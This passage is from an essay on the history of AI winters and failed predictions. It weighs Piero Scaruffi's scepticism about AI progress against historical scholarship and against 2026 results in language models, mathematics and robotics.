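Rosenblatt also already knew the limits of the simple perceptron. His 1961 book has a chapter on the "capabilities and deficiencies" of three-layer perceptrons, a long part on networks with more layers, and a section on sending corrections backward through a network, an early attempt at the problem that backpropagation later solved.

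Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed researchers involved in the controversy, questions what he calls the "official history", in which Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks could make no further progress, so researchers had to give them up. He argues that this version took hold because symbolic AI researchers were establishing their field as an institution and needed to justify its share of the money and authority. Specialists at the time disagreed about what the proofs meant, and people rewrote the history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert calls the standard version a "romantic story" in which he has a part.

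The dates support Olazaran. A neural network project at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money in 1966, and Rosenblatt had trouble keeping his own funding during the 1960s. Scaruffi himself notes that the first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), held in May 1969, had only two papers on neural networks. Few of its speakers could have changed their research because of a book published the same year, so the low number is a better sign that neural networks were already out of favour in AI. Minsky and Papert may have contributed to this, since their criticisms were known before the book appeared, but in that case the book confirmed a decline that had already begun.

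Research also continued under other names. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that the new definition of AI banished neural networks from most computer science departments "but it did not kill" them, and that much of the work on pattern recognition went on in engineering schools. Scaruffi limits his claim in the book to the United States, so Fukushima's work in Japan does not count against it, but Nestor, an American neural-network start-up founded in 1975, does. In his chapter on expert systems, Scaruffi also says that the lack of cheap computing power "condemned the connectionist approach", an explanation that does not depend on Minsky and Papert's book.

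### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Scaruffi gives no dates for the symbolic winters, but of the eight dated events on his list, seven fall between 1958 and 1972 and the last is the Lighthill Report of 1973. They lead up to the "first AI winter", which many popular accounts place between 1974 and 1980. Haigh argues that this winter never happened. His column about it is one of five that he describes in *History of AI* (Haigh, 2025) as adding up to a very short history of the field since 1955.

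His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the IJCAI conference in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books throughout the decade.

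These figures measure interest, and joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory, so they cannot show that funding held up everywhere, and in some places it clearly did not. In 1972 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended its support for Shakey, the robot in the *Life* article. The Stanford researchers then persuaded it to pay for much the same work on planning and vision, with a person carrying out the plans instead of a robot. Haigh accepts that the famous laboratories suffered, but points to a political cause missing from Scaruffi's list. During the Vietnam War, Congress became worried about the military's influence on universities and barred DARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose, which would have hurt AI even if nobody had made a foolish prediction.

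Scaruffi also describes substantial growth in these years. Rutgers University had a medical expert system called Casnet in 1972 and held the first workshop on AI in medicine in 1975. The University of Pittsburgh had Internist in 1974, and Tufts had another program in 1976. None of these universities was a traditional centre of AI, which fits Haigh's view that the field was spreading. If a winter requires a fall in both funding and interest, the 1970s had local funding cuts but no general winter.

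### Japan and the winter of the late 1980s

Haigh does recognize a winter that began in the late 1980s, and it fits Scaruffi's emphasis on exaggeration much better. The last entry on the list concerns the period just before that winter. In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project to build a supercomputer suited to symbolic AI. Scaruffi calls the American reaction a "wildly exaggerated" scare and compares it to the alarm over Sputnik.

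Haigh agrees in Communications of the ACM and names Feigenbaum as the leader of the campaign, which called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. The scare immediately brought in more money. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes, and in 1983 DARPA returned to AI on a large scale, with a self-driving military vehicle among its goals. The scare contributed to the winter only by helping to inflate a boom that could not last.

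In 1984, at the annual meeting of America's main AI society, Drew McDermott of Yale warned that excessive expectations "will eventually result in disaster". In his worst case, the military and Japanese projects would fail, the start-ups would close, and researchers would hurriedly rename their work to avoid any connection with AI. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell to a low around 1999.

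Besides exaggeration, the causes included budget cuts under President Reagan and the difficulty of maintaining expert systems. But McDermott's warning is stronger evidence for Scaruffi's view than anything on the list, because McDermott described, before the collapse, how inflated expectations would lead to it. Scaruffi, who entered the field a year later, leaves out both the warning and the collapse.

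## Does the history of failed predictions justify doubting present claims?

The history of failed predictions justifies checking present claims, but not dismissing them. Failed predictions are a good reason to distrust forecasters, but they are very weak evidence about what a new machine can do. Scaruffi made his case against the Singularity in 2016 and repeated much of it in 2018. Several of his own forecasts have since failed, mostly because he expected too little of AI.

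He never sets out the whole argument in one place, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Experts have promised intelligent machines again and again, and the press has repeated the promises without checking them.
2. The recent successes come mostly from old methods on faster computers, so real progress has been "negligible".
3. Earlier generations also lived through very fast change, and the growth of each new technology eventually slowed.
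4. People who don't know this history overrate their own time.
5. Belief in the Singularity resembles a religion, so people hold it for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

Scaruffi concludes that machines of superhuman intelligence are not coming any time soon. He says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with human-level intelligence rather than a single skill, would require a revolution in the field, but he doesn't call it impossible. He also softens the word "negligible" at the end of the book, where he accepts that there has been "a lot of progress" but credits better processors and surroundings people have arranged to suit machines, such as roads with clearly marked lanes.

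### What failed forecasts can show

Scaruffi says futurists get things wrong because they try to predict the future without studying the past. He collects forecasts from outside AI as well as the promises of AI researchers. A 1939 General Motors exhibit depicted driverless cars in 1960. In 1988, experts told the *Los Angeles Times Magazine* that the average middle-class family would have two household robots by 2013. In 2007, the consultancy Gartner predicted that 80% of Internet users would take part in virtual worlds by 2012.

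These are fair examples, and they should make anyone cautious about predicted dates. But a forecast is a different kind of claim from a report about an existing machine. Herbert Simon was wrong about what machines would do by 1985, but that has no bearing on whether a particular program can translate a letter today. We can only find that out by testing the program.

Scaruffi also selects failed predictions. He mentions that Isaac Asimov, writing in 1964 about the world of 2014, expected colonies on the Moon. But in the same article Asimov correctly predicted that people would be able to see as well as hear the person they telephoned, and that robots would be neither common nor very good. Pessimists made predictions too, and one of them, Bar-Hillel, is on Scaruffi's list of steps toward the AI winter. A fair count would need the successes and failures of both optimists and pessimists, which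 Scaruffi's list doesn't provide.

Scaruffi's explanation of past progress also weakens his conclusion. If faster computers and larger datasets produced the earlier successes, their continued growth was a reason to expect more. Scaruffi expected cheap computing to hold the field back because he thinks scarcity makes people inventive. His example is James Watt, who improved the steam engine while Britain was short of wood. Cheap computing may lead to fewer new ideas, but that is a weak reason to expect fewer results, since by his account past results did not depend much on new ideas.

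Scaruffi makes his best use of history in a chapter called "An Easy Science", where he complains that AI researchers escape the checks physicists face. In 1999, for example, *Science Daily* announced a neural network with superhuman speech recognition, and as far as he can tell nobody ever put it to practical use. When Google announced in 2012 that its self-driving cars had covered 300,000 miles, journalists did not ask on which roads or in what conditions. In May 2016 he tried Google's image-recognition app on ordinary objects, including a towel, a faucet, a pair of jeans and a clock, and it recognized only the clock.

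This is an argument for testing, and testing has improved. Independent organisations now test new models, and AI companies publish some mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check line by line. Scaruffi's complaint was reasonable in 2016, but it is much weaker against results like these.

### Was earlier change just as fast?

Scaruffi has good figures for his claim that earlier technologies also spread very quickly:

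| Technology in the United States | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Radio stations | 5 (1921) | 525 (1923) |
| Cars produced in a year | 11,200 (1903) | 1.5 million (1916) |
| Households with a telephone | 5% (1900) | 40% (1917) |

Car production doubled about every 22 months over those 13 years, slightly faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law. This supports his remark that Moore's law is "nothing special". Radio stations doubled about every three and a half months, almost exactly the pace that the evaluation organisation METR gives for AI in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. On METR's largely software tasks, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

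However, Scaruffi counts how many cars, stations and telephones there were, while METR measures what a model can do. A car built in 1916 was not 134 times better than one built in 1903. His numbers show that society has adopted new inventions very quickly before, but they can't show whether any earlier machine improved as fast as AI models are improving now.

Scaruffi is more convincing when he says that such growth doesn't last. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and the prediction was wrong. But we can know that growth will stop without knowing when. Cars, radio and telephones had changed daily life enormously by the time their growth slowed, so the comparison gives little support to people who expect AI to have small effects.

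### The comparison with religion

Scaruffi bases his comparison with religion partly on *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) by Robert Geraci of Manhattan College. Geraci finds the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in some AI enthusiasts' hopes of leaving their bodies and gaining eternal life and unlimited knowledge. Scaruffi adds that the Singularity reverses the usual religious story, because its believers expect people to create a superior intelligence rather than to have been created by one. He also compares how bloggers spread news of AI feats to how word of a miracle spread from Fátima, Portugal, in 1917.

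All this may help explain why some people accept weak evidence. It doesn't show that they are wrong, because people can believe something true for bad reasons. It is also irrelevant to more modest claims, such as that a program can write working software, which people can test rather than take on faith.

Scaruffi's lecture slides list apocalypses that people have expected, including the year 1000, the end of the Mayan calendar and nuclear war. Including nuclear war undermines the list, because in the book he warns that it could make the planet uninhabitable and that more countries now have the weapons. So he doesn't think a danger is imaginary just because it hasn't happened yet.

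### His own forecasts about language and software

In 2016 Scaruffi called progress in language "most disheartening". He reprinted a conversation from 1970 with SHRDLU, a program that answered questions about a small world of coloured blocks, and thought it better than some digital assistants then on sale. He wrote that at the current rate it might take "centuries" to build a machine that could talk with him the way his friends did.

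Scaruffi (2018) goes further in *The Timeframe of Artificial General Intelligence*, a chapter that he had republished by then, two years later. He estimates that a machine able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks is about 200,000 years away, because evolution would need roughly that long to produce another species as intelligent as ours. If engineers simply keep improving existing machines, his estimate for one that can hold a conversation like his own is "Never". He explains that he is projecting the slow progress he has witnessed. Yet he criticizes Ray Kurzweil, who projected fast progress, for extending the present into the future.

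ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The following April, Scaruffi (2023) wrote in *Generative A.I. in Context* that the method "works", unlike the AI of his own generation, which "remains an unrealized utopia". He said that ChatGPT writes better than most people and that "we cloned the human mind, but not the human body". He also wondered whether a mind is so special if a program that predicts the next word can write so articulately.

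He still complains that chatbots invent facts and write "really bad poetry", and he thinks they fail the Turing test because their makers have trained them not to have opinions. He also asks whether language models attract so much money because they are better than the alternatives or only because they are easier to build. His example of a neglected alternative is NooK, a program that beat eight world champions at bridge in 2022 with a logical method from 1990. But these complaints don't amount to calling progress negligible. They date from April 2023, and he has since extended his timeline to 2025 without adding a new assessment there.

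Scaruffi could defend "Never" by pointing out that he was talking about small improvements to existing machines. In the 2023 slides he compares the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, with John von Neumann's general plan for the computer. On that view the transformer was a breakthrough, but Google published it in 2017, before he repeated his estimate in 2018. If he instead calls the transformer a refinement of older networks, then small improvements were enough and "Never" was wrong.

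He had also predicted in 2016 that the next breakthrough in deep learning would come from a large new dataset, not a new concept. That was about half right, because language models needed both an enormous collection of text and the transformer.

He was also too pessimistic about software. In 2016 he wrote that no machine was remotely close to repairing a washing machine, "let alone a software bug". By 2023 he accepted that chatbots could write code, though he said most of it didn't work without a lot of human correction. According to METR, the best models in March 2025 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

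Scaruffi used to ask believers in accelerating progress what machines could do that they could not do five years earlier. In 2016 people usually answered with small refinements, such as sharper phone cameras, or with claims he considered false. METR's results are a much better answer, and it took less than two years to get them.

One of Scaruffi's forecasts from 2016 looks rather good. He wrote that robots would replace Silicon Valley engineers long before they could replace a barefoot pillow seller at a bus station, who has to find the most likely customer in a crowd of hurried travellers. No machine has taken over the engineer's whole job, but writing code has turned out to be easier to automate than selling pillows at a bus station.

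### Is performing a task the same as being intelligent?

Scaruffi's best reply is that he never denied that machines would perform impressive tasks, only that this made them intelligent in the way people are. In *Humankind 2.0*, a set of interview notes, Scaruffi (2016) gives the example of a robot that folds towels. A person would put aside a towel that was wet or had a hole in it, knowing what towels are for, but the robot folds them all. *Artificial Shallow Intelligence* (Scaruffi, 2018) makes a similar point about a program that beats the world champion at Go but needs thousands of new examples before it can play on a board of a different size.

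These were good objections to the systems of the time. In *How not to Build an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), he observes that each neural network does one thing well, while people and even animals use the same brain for thousands of tasks. The leading models no longer have this limitation, since a single language model can translate, write software and work on mathematics. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) describes how the testing firm Artificial Analysis even used such models to control a simulated humanoid robot.

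Mathematics is a harder case for Scaruffi, who says that neural networks "recognize" but do not "think", and that their successes come from brute force and large collections of human examples. Open problems are a good test of this claim because they have no human solution to copy. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. One AI result that year was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao considered it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the counterexample.

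Scaruffi could answer that the machines still use far more resources than a person. He estimates that AlphaGo ran on 440,000 watts, or 200 watts for each of its 2,200 processors, while a human brain needs about 20. He suggests giving both players 20 watts and seeing who wins. The comparison is a fair measure of efficiency and matters for costs, but using more energy doesn't stop a machine from doing the task.

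Scaruffi could also base his doubts on consciousness, which he counts among the cognitive tasks. He says that leaving it out would be like leaving Beethoven out of the list of musicians because nobody can explain his talent. Relying on consciousness would make his position almost impossible to refute, because he also says that nobody can be certain even that other people are conscious, so no performance by a machine could settle the matter. It would also make his position less useful, because a machine's effects on jobs, science and safety depend on what it does.

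### Robots and the fear that AI will come too late

Scaruffi's own hopes for AI also depend on performance. He writes that he isn't afraid of intelligent machines but is afraid that they "will not come soon enough". He wants robots that shop, clean, check blood pressure and remind people to take their medicine, because populations are ageing and most old people will not be able to afford full-time human care. He also wants robots to clear landmines and clean up after nuclear accidents. He adds that if the world ends poverty within 50 years, it will need robots to collect the garbage, because nobody will want that job. None of these tasks requires a robot to be conscious or to write poetry.

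Scaruffi's pessimism about robots has held up much better than his pessimism about language. In the interview notes, he compares several inventions 47 years after they first appeared. By that age, the car had sold in the tens of millions, and 95% of American homes had a television. Shakey, the first mobile robot, reached the same age in 2016, when hardly anyone owned a robot as good as Shakey. In 2023 he still called robotics "Disappointing" and said the body had turned out to be the difficult part.

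The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept in a factory, the kind of orderly place where Scaruffi expects machines to do well. In Artificial Analysis's simulated test, the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks. Neither result comes close to showing that a robot could look after an old person at home.

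Some older predictions about robots can't yet be counted as failures or successes. The organisers of RoboCup, a yearly soccer tournament for robots, aim for robots to beat the human World Cup champions by 2050, according to Scientific American's *Human-Free Kick* (2002). At the 2002 tournament, a robot striker approached the ball "step by agonizingly slow step". The deadline is still more than 20 years away.

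### Has another winter followed?

If the boom that began in 2012 had followed the pattern of earlier ones, it should have ended by now. The expert-system companies were in trouble within about seven years of their first successes, but fourteen years after AlexNet, money is still pouring into AI. Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips for AI data centres, doubled its quarterly revenue from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026).

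That doesn't rule out another AI winter. Interest also peaked just before the last one, and investors may well have paid too much again. But a winter would not make existing models less capable, and companies could keep using them, as they did with the rules from expert systems.

A better case for caution concerns how fast AI changes the rest of society. Scaruffi touches on this in 2016 when he says that futurists underestimate how much society shapes the future. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan develop a similar idea in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). Unlike Scaruffi, who considers progress negligible, they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable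 answers and on open-ended ones, which is a reason not to assume that success in mathematics will carry over to management or care work.

Scaruffi proposed a test that fits this view. If progress were accelerating, he wrote, productivity growth should accelerate too, but it had averaged 1.3% a year over the previous 30 years, down from 1.8% in the 40 years before that. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. This growth is faster than either of his averages, but far slower than the improvement in the models.
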